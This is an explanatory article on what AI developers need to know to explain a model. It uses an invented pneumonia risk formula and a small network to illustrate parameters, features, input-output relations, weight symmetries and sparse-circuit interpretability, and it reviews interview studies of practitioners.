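# What AI developers need to know to explain a model: parameters, features, input-output relations and context

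## What a trained model consists of and what it means to explain it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in numbers that describe a case, such as a patient or a photograph, and returns other numbers, such as a probability. Its developers rarely write the rule that links the two. They choose a general form for the function, and a training procedure fills in the details. In a large model, those details are millions or billions of numbers, and even the developers usually cannot tell from them why a given input led to a given output. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make such models understandable to people.

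*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and concluded that developers, the people who build, train, test or repair a model, need information about its internal workings, while most other people want to know why it produced a certain result. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for using "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably, so it helps to define the main terms using a model small enough to write out in full.

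### An invented pneumonia model

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, for each patient who arrives with pneumonia, the chance that the patient will die. The following model is an invention, numbers included, and has no medical authority:

$$\text{score} = -3 + 0.05 \times (\text{age} - 50) + 1.2 \times \text{low blood pressure} - 0.7 \times \text{asthma}$$

"Low blood pressure" and "asthma" each stand for 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The score can be any number, so the logistic function then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

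$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, and the further the score falls below 0, the closer the probability comes to zero.

For a 70-year-old with asthma and normal blood pressure, age adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the score, blood pressure adds nothing and asthma subtracts 0.7. The score is then −2.7 and the probability of death about 6.3%. Without asthma, the same patient would have a score of −2.0 and a probability of about 11.9%.

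This is odd because asthma is a disease of the airways, and hardly anyone would expect it to make pneumonia safer. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula doesn't contain the reason for the minus sign.

The model's three inputs (age, low blood pressure and asthma) are its *input features*. The four numbers −3, 0.05, 1.2 and −0.7 are its *parameters*, also called weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when someone uses the model. The 50 is not a parameter, because the developer picked it by hand for convenience and training does not change it.

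An *input-output relation* is the way the output changes as the inputs change. Adding asthma lowers the probability by 5.6 percentage points for the 70-year-old with normal blood pressure, and by nearly 13 points, from 31.0% to 18.2%, for a 70-year-old with low blood pressure. The parameter is −0.7 in both cases, but the two people start at different points on the logistic curve, which is steeper near 50% than near zero. A developer who knows the parameter therefore still has to work out the relation.

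### How training sets the parameters

A real model of this form would get its parameters from records of past patients, each listing the three input features and whether the patient died. The parameters start at arbitrary values, often zero or small random numbers. The computer calculates the model's probability for a record and compares it with the actual outcome using a *loss function*, a penalty for being wrong. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For the patient with a 6.3% predicted risk of death, the penalty is about 0.07 if the patient survives and about 2.8 if the patient dies.

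Calculus then gives the direction in which to move each parameter to shrink the penalty. In this model, the computer subtracts the predicted probability from the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), multiplies the difference by the parameter's input and a small step size, and adds the result to the parameter. With a step size of 0.01, the death of our asthma patient would move the asthma parameter from −0.7 to about −0.691. The blood-pressure parameter would not move, since its input was 0. The computer repeats this over all the records many times, until the total penalty stops falling.

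This procedure sets the parameter to the value that best fits the records, without checking whether asthma causes or prevents anything. Dam, Tran and Ghose (2018) point out in *Explainable Software Analytics* that most machine-learning algorithms identify correlations, not causes.

### Adding a hidden layer

In the pneumonia formula the inputs feed straight into the score. A neural network puts intermediate calculations in between. Each takes place in a *node*, or neuron, which Dam and colleagues define as "a simple non-linear function of several inputs". A row of nodes between the inputs and the output is a *hidden layer*. Here is an equally invented version of the pneumonia model with two hidden nodes:

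$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.03 \times (\text{age} - 50) + 2.4 \times \text{low blood pressure})$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.07 \times (\text{age} - 50) - 2 \times \text{asthma})$$

$$\text{score} = -3 + 0.5 \times h_1 + 0.5 \times h_2$$

The "max" replaces any negative sum with 0. It is the non-linear part, and without it the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum like the original formula.

The number that a node produces for a particular input is its *activation*. For the 70-year-old with asthma, the activations are 0.6 and 0. For the same patient without asthma, they are 0.6 and 1.4. Activations change from patient to patient, unlike parameters. The network has eleven parameters, counting the connections whose weight is zero and each hidden node's constant, which is also zero here. The second node computes something like "age, unless the patient has asthma", a quantity that nobody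 chose and that medicine has no name for.

(In a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of tests, "node" means the point where one such test divides the cases. Dam and colleagues give the example of a test on whether a measure of a source file's complexity is below 0.05.)

For 70-year-olds the network and the simple formula produce identical probabilities. At other ages they part ways over asthma:

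| Patient with asthma and normal blood pressure | Simple formula | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Age 70 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Age 80 | 10.0% | 7.6% |

Someone who can read the formulas has *white-box access*, while someone who can only enter patients' details and see the resulting probabilities has *black-box access*. If all the test patients were 70, the person with black-box access could not tell the two models apart. More varied tests would reveal the difference in behaviour, but not the two nodes that cause it. People also call a model a "black box" when it is too complicated for anyone to follow. This is a different sense of the term, because a developer may have every parameter of a large network on disk and still find it opaque.

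### An explanation answers a question

A printout of all eleven parameters would describe the network completely, but whether it would explain anything depends on what someone wanted to know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) is a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but allows that explanations can also answer "what" and "how" questions. It distinguishes the explainer, who gives the explanation, from the *explainee*, who receives it.

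Miller's main finding is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders, and gives a table of their features. Based on that table, the number of legs is a good answer to "why a bee and not a spider?" It doesn't answer "why a bee and not a fly?", since both have six legs. A good answer to that question is the bee's stinger and extra wings.

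The same is true of the pneumonia model. Answering "Why 6.3%?" requires the whole sum. Answering "Why 6.3% for this patient and 11.9% for another?" requires only the differences between them, and if they have the same age and blood pressure, the answer is asthma. The answer to "Why 6.3% yesterday and 18.2% today?" is that the patient's blood pressure fell overnight. Dam and colleagues, who classify why-questions in a similar way, point out that contrastive explanations are often easier to produce because the explainer can ignore everything the two cases share.

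Developers may need answers to more than why-questions. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists other questions, such as whether a model relies on irrelevant marks in an image or whether more layers would improve it. The paper compares an explanation method to a statistic such as the average, because it reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as an average reduces a large set of data to one. Formally, an explanation method is a rule *F* that takes the model *f*, a distribution of possible inputs *D* and, where needed, one particular case *x*, and returns a short list of numbers. On this view, calculating the numbers is easier than establishing which human question they answer. The numbers help only if that question is clear, and the paper argues that for many published methods it is not.

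Their worry already applies to the question "how important is asthma?". The answer could be −0.7, the change in the score; 5.6 percentage points, the change in this patient's probability; or the average change over all the hospital's patients. Each is a correct calculation, but they answer different questions. None of them answers "does asthma protect people with pneumonia?", which is a question about patients, not the model. The most useful definition for developers therefore widens Miller's slightly, so that an explanation is an answer to someone's question about a model, whether or not the question begins with "why".

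### Local or global, specific or agnostic, built in or added

A *local explanation* accounts for one output. For example, age raised this patient's score by 1 and asthma lowered it by 0.7. A *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour over all its inputs. In the simple formula, for example, every ten years of age add 0.5 to the score for every patient. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression (2026)*, which concerns weather and climate models, gives the examples of a farmer deciding when to plant, who may need an explanation of a single forecast, and a government body that sets water policy, which may need a view of the model as a whole. In the simple pneumonia formula, the two kinds of explanation are similar because asthma always lowers the score by 0.7. In the network, asthma lowers the score by 0.35 at age 60, 0.7 at 70 and 1.0 at 80, so a local explanation of one patient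 would mislead anyone who applied it to the rest.

A *model-specific method* works only for one kind of model because it uses that model's internal structure. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI (2025)* gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the output. They require a neural network or another model from which one can calculate gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. A *model-agnostic method* needs only inputs and outputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, collects the model's outputs for them and fits a simple model to the results. Dam and colleagues illustrate the idea with a line of program code. If deleting the "++" from a loop changes the network's output, the "++" probably mattered.

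Model-agnostic methods need only black-box access, so they are practical for a hospital that has bought a model from a vendor and cannot see inside it. However, Innani and colleagues report that some of these methods must run the model thousands of times for a single microscope slide, and that blanking out part of a slide creates an image unlike any real tissue, which distorts the result.

The literature does not apply these labels consistently. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a prediction backwards through a network's layers to find the inputs that led to it. Innani and colleagues place it in a family of methods that are typically model-specific, while Theis and colleagues list it as model-agnostic. By the definitions above it is model-specific, because it only works on models with layers.

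Some models are *interpretable by design*, meaning a person can follow the calculation itself, as with the simple pneumonia formula or a small decision tree. Others need a separate procedure, such as LIME, to explain them *post hoc*, after the model is finished. Most explanation techniques for large language models are post hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models (2026)*. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) (2025)* warns that a post hoc explanation may not follow the model's actual calculation. Even models with a simple form can be hard to understand. Dam and colleagues note that large decision trees are hard to comprehend, but they also cite an experiment in which 100 non-expert users found larger trees more understandable, so size alone seems to be a poor guide to how well people will understand a tree.

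Innani and colleagues treat these three distinctions as independent. LIME is post hoc, model-agnostic and local. A partial dependence plot is also post hoc and model-agnostic, but it is global. For the pneumonia model, such a plot would show the average predicted risk with every patient's age set to 50, then 60, and so on.

### Who is asking

If an explanation answers someone's question, it matters who is asking. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019) argue in *Can we do better explanations?* that research on explainable AI had paid too little attention to this, and they divide the people who receive explanations into three groups. The first is developers and AI researchers. The second is *domain experts*, such as doctors or lawyers, who know the field in which people use the model but not necessarily AI. The third is *lay users*, the people affected by the model's output, such as a patient with a diagnosis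 or an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan. A lay user in this sense has no training in machine learning and may never use the system directly.

According to Ribera and Lapedriza, developers want to verify and improve the model, domain experts mainly want to learn from it, and lay users want to know the reasons for a decision that affects them. A developer might ask whether the asthma parameter of −0.7 comes from a fault in the data or in the training. A doctor might ask whether it agrees with what she has seen on the ward, and a patient with asthma might ask why the hospital is sending him home.

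These groups are approximate. *Beyond Expertise and Roles (2021)* sorts people by what they know and where they learned it instead of by job title, partly because a title leaves out much of what a person knows and does. A doctor can become familiar with diagnostic software over years of using it, and a user with no technical role who reports a bug is taking part in development.

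## What developers ask about a model, and the evidence for it

In their review, Theis and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center say that developers need to know the weighting of individual parameters, features or nodes, and the relation between inputs and outputs. They say existing explanation methods can largely provide this. Developers may also need *contextual information*, or facts about the model's use or development that the model does not store. Theis and colleagues say that common explanation methods rarely address it, and that obtaining it requires at least a *human-in-the-loop* approach, in which people contribute knowledge, corrections or judgement while they build or use the model. Interviews with practitioners support parts of this claim, but Theis and colleagues base it on other sources.

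### Where the claim comes from

Theis and colleagues did the review to prepare for designing an AI assistant for air traffic controllers. They searched several databases between August and October 2022, started from 521 records, assessed 109 in detail and reviewed 48. The abstract gives 236 articles, which matches none of these stages. The starting figure is also hard to reproduce, because the database counts in the paper add up to only 511, even before 11 duplicates were removed.

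The selection criteria matter more than the arithmetic. An article had to contain results on explainability and on users' acceptance of systems that people collaborate with, so a study of engineers repairing a model was unlikely to be included. Theis and colleagues cite six works on developers as an audience, and one of them is about Slovak citizens' acceptance of robots.

The sentence about parameters, features and nodes cites two short papers. The one by Dam and colleagues sets out a research agenda and reports no survey. It is about software engineers who receive a model's predictions, for example that a source file probably contains a bug. These engineers know software, but somebody else may have built the model, so they are closer to domain experts than to the model's developers. The list of "parameters, features, or nodes" seems to come from a passage on the components of simple models,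 where a node is a branching point in a decision tree. Dam and colleagues also mention that researchers often visualize the activations and weights of neural networks, but did not ask any developers whether this helps.

The other paper, *Don't Forget Your Roots!* (Jentzsch and Hochgeschwender, 2019), is a position paper on using provenance records, which document where data and models came from. Jentzsch also co-wrote the review. Neither paper includes a survey of AI developers, so the claim needs other support, though it may still be right.

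### Four kinds of why-question

Dam and colleagues distinguish transparency of the entire model, of its individual components (such as features and parameters) and of the learning algorithm. These distinctions are more useful for sorting developers' questions than for showing which ones developers ask. A developer of the invented pneumonia formula has all three kinds of transparency, because she can follow the whole calculation, knows what each feature means and knows how training arrived at −0.7 for asthma. Since she knows how training produced that number, she knows to look in the patient records for why it is negative.

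They also divide why-questions into four types. Suppose the hospital counts a predicted risk of 10% or more as high. The 70-year-old from the earlier example, who has asthma and normal blood pressure, has a predicted risk of 6.3%.

| Type of question | Software example from Dam and colleagues | The developer's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why is file A defective? | Why does the model rate this patient as low-risk? | The whole sum: −3 + 1 − 0.7 = −2.7, which is 6.3% |
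| Contrast between properties | Why is file A defective rather than clean? | Why low-risk rather than high-risk? | High risk starts at a score of about −2.2. Without the asthma term the score would be −2.0 |
| Contrast between objects | Why is file A defective, while file B is clean? | Why is this patient low-risk and that one high-risk? | They have the same age and blood pressure, but only this one has asthma |
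| Contrast over time | Why did the model start to class an issue as delayed after three days? | Why was this patient high-risk last month and low-risk today? | The patient's record is the same, but retraining moved the asthma parameter from −0.1 to −0.7 |

To answer the question about time, a doctor would look for a change in the patient, but a developer also has to check whether the model changed. With the old parameter, the risk was 10.9%, just above the threshold. The developer needs both versions of the model to find this out. To find out why the parameter changed, she also needs to know what changed in the training records, and neither version contains that information.

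In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions in nine categories, mostly by identifying what existing explanation methods can answer. Three categories concern the training data, the output and the model's performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made a prediction, why it did not make a different one, what would happen if an input changed, which changes would produce a different prediction, and which would leave it the same.

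They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about the questions that users of AI products ask. Of 170 questions, 124 fitted the bank and 22 were too specific to one product to count, such as a request for the summary of an article. The bank missed the other 24, about one in six of the 148 that counted. The designers were reporting what other people ask, so this is only indirect evidence about developers. Still, developers would also need to ask several of these questions, such as how large the training sample was, whether it was biased and what was missing from it, and a model's parameters do not record the answers.

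### Why developers use explanations

Two other studies from 2020 interviewed people who build models. Theis and colleagues cite neither these studies nor the IBM study, although all three came out about two years before the search.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organizations. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, led the interviews with around twenty data scientists whose teams did not yet use such tools. Most of these data scientists struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would help them locate the fault. The other thirty or so people described how their organizations already used explanations. Most deployed explanations served machine-learning engineers who were debugging a model, and few reached the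 people whom the model affected. In the paper's table of eight examples, the audience was engineers in five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

A later study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), found a different main motive in interviews with 15 people who work on models that process language. Nine or ten of them were from industry (the paper gives both figures). Their most common reason for using explanations was to justify the model's outputs to users, clients or regulators. The paper's table of motives lists debugging for only four of the 15, although the text gives three more participants as examples.

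These results are compatible, because Bhatt and colleagues recorded who reads the explanations and Dhaini and colleagues recorded what people want them for. An engineer may study an explanation to defend the model to a client. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Many said that debugging gave them confidence in their own models, but that persuading others often took precedence. One data scientist in finance described giving auditors and compliance staff plots that they could pass on to their superiors. As the auditors and compliance staff came to trust his team, it gained more freedom in its choice of models.

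None of these samples can show how common each motive is among developers in general. Hong and colleagues started with industry acquaintances who had experience with the subject, and Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews. Developers who never think about explanations are probably missing from both samples.

### What they look at

According to Hong and colleagues, people who build models examine them in three main ways. They test individual cases, including some with known answers and some unusual ones that might cause errors. They rank the input features by importance and check whether the ranking is plausible. One consultant said that the top features are usually banal, and that he begins to learn something at the fifth or sixth. They also compare models, especially new versions with old ones, but have no established method or common set of tools for doing so.

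Trying cases and ranking features both concern the relation between inputs and outputs, so this part of the claim by Theis and colleagues has good support. There is much less about individual parameters and nodes. This could mean that developers don't need them, or that they don't have tools that make them useful. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because most of the people whom Hong and colleagues interviewed wanted better tools for understanding the mechanism by which a neural network makes its predictions. Similarly, nobody whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global explanation method, though some had studied such methods in research. (The study concentrated on local methods, so it may have missed some uses.)

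Weights and gradients do matter when training goes wrong. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers who maintain neural networks. The interviewees watched the gradients to see whether a network was still learning, and they had encountered weights too large for the computer to represent. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but their examples show that developers can have reasons to look at weights other than to explain a prediction.

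The same four named poor input data as one of the most common sources of failure. One of the four found that a model was especially bad at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. The remedy was to find more data with such names and retrain. To do this, the researcher needed the model's accuracy for each group and some idea of what the training data lacked, and a list of weights would not have helped much. Other faults lie in the software around the model. A lead data scientist whom Hong and colleagues interviewed recalled asking another data scientist to check the parameters before they integrated a model into a larger system. The other data scientist said to use the ones from last time. When something then went wrong, the hard part was finding out whether the model or the surrounding system was at fault.

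Theis and colleagues conclude that existing methods match the needs of model developers, but 11 of the 15 practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed considered the methods they used insufficient. The most popular methods were LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. In the interviews by Hong and colleagues, the data scientist in finance complained that LIME gave him very different results on each run. He said SHAP was consistent but still only an estimate.

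This means developers have to check the explanation as well as the model. They want high *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Developers can avoid this problem by using only models that a person can read directly. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only such models. The other 34 used post hoc methods, and nine of those 34 also used readable models.

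### Developers who cannot see the weights

Large language models make the first half of the claim harder to apply. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said their usual methods become infeasible on these models because the models are so large and complex. Many developers also build software on another company's model by writing instructions, or *prompts*, that their program sends to it. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites the code-hosting company GitHub, which counted 700,000 new projects in a year that use language models in this way.

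Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 such developers, watched eight at work and surveyed 50, including those eight. Thirteen of the interviewees and all eight of those watched used closed models. It is debatable whether these people count as the model's developers, because they do not train it, but they do test its behaviour and try to correct it. They have only black-box access, so parameters and nodes are of no use to them.

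The study listed 50 things developers need to know when they change a prompt. Liang and colleagues compared the list with 72 research and commercial tools and found 16 needs that no tool addressed, including four of the most important. Even where a tool existed, most developers found the information by hand. They still have to decide what the software should do, judge whether the outputs match that and work out what to change if they don't. The model may give different outputs for the same input, so one before-and-after comparison is poor evidence that a change of wording had an effect. Liang and colleagues think some of the 50 needs may never be fully met, because the models are opaque and partly random.

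*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) accepts this limit and proposes debugging a language model from the outside. The developer detects a problem, gathers evidence, analyses the model's behaviour and refines the system, repeating these steps as needed. The procedure is meant to work on any model, whether or not the developer can see inside it.

Language models can also write explanations in ordinary words. For *ExCritique* (2026), researchers interviewed nine AI practitioners about how they judge such explanations. Three had never had to evaluate explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations or summaries.

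### Tasks and the information they need

The interviews suggest five tasks, each of which calls for different information.

| Task | What the developer needs to know | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | Which inputs the model handles badly and what they have in common; which features moved the output; whether the input data are sound; during training, the gradients and any extreme weights | Bhatt and colleagues; Zohra and Johnson |
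| Verify | Whether the model passes test cases; whether its important features make sense; how much small input changes alter the output | Bhatt and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
| Improve | Which features are redundant; what data to collect; how a new version differs from the old one | Bhatt and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
| Monitor after release | How far the inputs have moved away from the training data, and whether this affects features that matter to the model | Bhatt and colleagues |
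| Justify to others | The reasons for particular outputs, in terms the listener understands; what each feature means; when the model may fail | Dhaini and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |

Developers often need more than one kind of information, for example when they monitor a model. One organization in the study by Bhatt and colleagues could already calculate how much each feature was drifting, but wanted to combine this with how much each feature affected the model. In the simple pneumonia formula, if the hospital's patients become ten years older on average, the average score rises by 0.5. If the share of patients with asthma rises from 10% to 20%, the average score falls by only 0.07. A developer who saw only the drift might worry equally about both changes.

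Verification usually needs another person too. A ranking of features can show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but a doctor has to point out that this is suspicious. Hong and colleagues call people in this role "model breakers" and found that builders start consulting them before a model exists, when choosing features. Dhaini and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts. Without medical knowledge, the engineer may not understand the explanations and may ignore them.

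### Development and operation

The people who operate a finished system have different tasks from its developers. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation in the EU, published guidance that defines explainability. Theis and colleagues report that, under this definition, an AI application is explainable if it can give people understandable information, relevant to them, about how it arrives at its results. Which information is relevant depends on whether a person is developing the system or using it to direct aircraft.

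For air traffic control, Theis and colleagues recommend giving developers information about the data, the model's internal operations and its input-output relations. Controllers need to know about the system's results and behaviour, including which features and rules contributed to a result. Theis and colleagues recommend giving controllers explanations when there are no conflicts to resolve and the workload is low.

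Theis and colleagues also describe a study of autonomous vessels that found a similar division. Developers, engineers and expert users wanted information about the models and the training data. The crew and operators wanted to know what the vessel was doing, what it would do next and when they should take over. Passengers wanted confirmation that the vessel could detect other objects and avoid hitting them.

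## Parameters: what a weight does and does not tell

In the simple pneumonia formula, each weight can be explained in one sentence. The score is the natural logarithm of the *odds*, which are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, so adding to the score multiplies the odds. The asthma weight of −0.7 multiplies them by *e*<sup>−0.7</sup>, or about 0.5. For a 70-year-old, asthma lowers the odds from 0.135 to 0.067 with normal blood pressure and from 0.449 to 0.223 with low blood pressure. The odds halve for both patients, although the drop in probability differs. Low blood pressure multiplies the odds by 3.3, and each extra year of age multiplies them by 1.05.

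### Comparing weights

A developer who ranked the three weights by size would put low blood pressure first, asthma next and age last. But changing the unit for age would change the size of its weight without changing the predictions. If the hospital recorded age in decades instead of years, the weight would be 0.5. If it recorded age in centuries, the weight would be 5 and age would come first.

The usual remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The weight then gives the change in the score for a typical difference between patients. Suppose the patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, 20% of the patients have low blood pressure and 10% have asthma:

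| Input | Weight as recorded | Standard deviation | Weight on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Low blood pressure | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Asthma | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.21 |

Age now ranks first. But the new weights depend on the hospital's patients as well as on the model. In a hospital for very old patients, where ages might have a standard deviation of only 4 years, the weight for age would be 0.20, slightly behind asthma. Low blood pressure still adds 1.2 to the score of any patient who has it, however rare it is.

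### When inputs overlap

The sign of a weight can be misleading even when inputs share a scale. Suppose the hospital adds two inputs, a patient's temperature in the ear and in the mouth, both in degrees above 37 °C. One version of the model gives them weights of 2 and 0, and another gives them 5 and −3. If both thermometers show 1.5 degrees of fever, both versions add 3 to the score. If the mouth thermometer shows 1.6 instead, the first version still adds 3 and the second adds 2.7. The predictions are close, but anyone who reads the second version's weights would think that a higher mouth temperature makes pneumonia less dangerous.

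Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*. The two versions differ by three times the gap between the thermometers, so when the gap is tiny, both fit the training records about equally well. Replacing a few patients in the records could change which version is chosen. This matters little for the predictions as long as the thermometers closely agree. But if the mouth thermometer breaks and always shows 37 °C, a patient with 1.5 degrees of fever in the ear gets 3 points from one version and 7.5 from the other.

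A weight's sign can change even when inputs overlap much less than this. Dam and colleagues give the example of cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. They say its association with defects might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as the number of lines of code. Long files tend to have more paths, so without the line count, the weight for complexity partly reflects length. With the line count, the weight reflects how complexity relates to defects among files of equal length, and this relationship can have the opposite sign.

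The −0.7 for asthma likewise compares patients of the same age and blood pressure. Caruana and colleagues found a similar effect in a real pneumonia model. If the hospital added an input for how quickly each patient received treatment, the asthma weight might shrink or change sign. A developer can retrain the model on several random samples of the records to see whether the weight's sign stays the same, but this will not reveal the effect of an input that nobody recorded.

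### Trees, rules and curves

To read a decision tree, a person starts at the top node, answers its test, follows the matching branch and repeats this until they reach a *leaf*, which holds the prediction. The tests along the path are the reason for the prediction. Dam and colleagues add that a tree uses only some of the features, and that the features nearest the top are the most relevant. A feature's absence is weaker evidence about its relevance, because a tree may test one of two overlapping features at the top and never use the other, although the other would have done almost as well.

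A rule list is a tree with a single long branch. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Its only rules are to predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and to predict no arrest for everyone else.

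The program that produced it, CORELS, searches for the list that minimizes the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Rudin says that older programs, which add conditions one at a time, might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. An unreadable tree may therefore be due to the program that built it rather than the complexity of the problem.

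But some problems need large trees. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. A tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves. A doctor could still follow one patient through ten tests, so the local explanation stays short. But a developer who wanted to know whether asthma ever lowers the predicted risk would have to compare hundreds of paths.

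A *generalized additive model* keeps the sum from the pneumonia formula but replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\text{score} = c + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{low blood pressure}) + f_3(\text{asthma})$$

The developer plots each curve with the input along the bottom and its contribution to the score up the side. The age curve might be flat until 50, rise slowly until 70 and then climb steeply, a shape that a single weight could not represent. To explain a prediction, she finds the patient's value on each graph and adds up the contributions.

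Only the shape of a curve has a meaning, because the developer can raise the whole age curve by 1 and lower the constant *c* by 1 without changing any prediction. Collinearity also affects curves. When two inputs overlap, part of one input's curve can be moved to the other's, just as weight could be moved between the thermometers. A plain additive model cannot reproduce the earlier two-node network, in which the effect of asthma depends on age, unless the developer adds a joint term for age and asthma. Three inputs have three possible pairs, but 50 inputs have 1,225, and few people would look at that many graphs.

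### One network, many sets of weights

Reading a neural network's weights one by one runs into a more basic problem. Consider two tiny networks, each with one input *x* and one hidden neuron. One computes 2 × max(0, 3*x*) and the other computes 0.5 × max(0, 12*x*). Both give 6*x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so they are the same function. The incoming weight is four times as large in one of them, but the outgoing weight is a quarter of the size. In general, for any positive number α,

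$$a \times \max(0,\; wx + b) = \frac{a}{\alpha} \times \max(0,\; \alpha wx + \alpha b)$$

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) calls such a change a *parameter space symmetry*, meaning a change to the parameters that leaves the output the same for every input. In the pneumonia network, the first hidden node has incoming weights of 0.03 for age and 2.4 for low blood pressure, and an outgoing weight of 0.5. A developer could change these to 0.3, 24 and 0.05 without altering any patient's predicted risk.

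She could also swap the two hidden nodes, as long as she moved each node's weights with it. A layer of *d* hidden neurons has one free scaling factor per neuron and *d*! possible orders (1 × 2 × … × *d*), according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and for 1,000 neurons the number of orders has 2,568 digits. Exact rescaling requires a function like max(0, *z*), but reordering works with any function that the network applies to each neuron separately.

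This makes it hard to compare two versions of a network. In the earlier example of a patient whose risk fell below the threshold after retraining, the developer could see that the asthma weight had moved from −0.1 to −0.7. If she had retrained a network from new random starting values, the neuron in a given position might have had a completely different role. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting values express similar functions but have parameters that are far apart. Recent work suggests that matching up their neurons may bring the parameters of some of these networks close together.

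Combinations of weights are more informative than single weights. In the pneumonia network, the path from age through the first node adds 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 to the score per year, however the developer scales the node. The path through the second node adds 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035. Together they add 0.05, the age weight in the simple formula, but only when both nodes are active. In patients with asthma, the second node outputs 0 until they are about 78 and a half, so the weight of 0.07 has no effect on the score of a 70-year-old with asthma, and an extra year adds only 0.015. A developer can check all of this by hand with two nodes, but a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has 10<sup>30</sup> paths from each input to the output.

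### Networks with few weights to read

Another approach is to train the network so that there are fewer weights to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix (a table of weights) and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first and then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

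The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of nodes and connections that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. On average, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well.

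The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, a component that brings information forward from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the text should end. A person can say what each weight in this circuit is for because so few other weights surround it.

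The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. However, the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task. They closely examined three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

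Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still reports both the extra computation and the limit on size.

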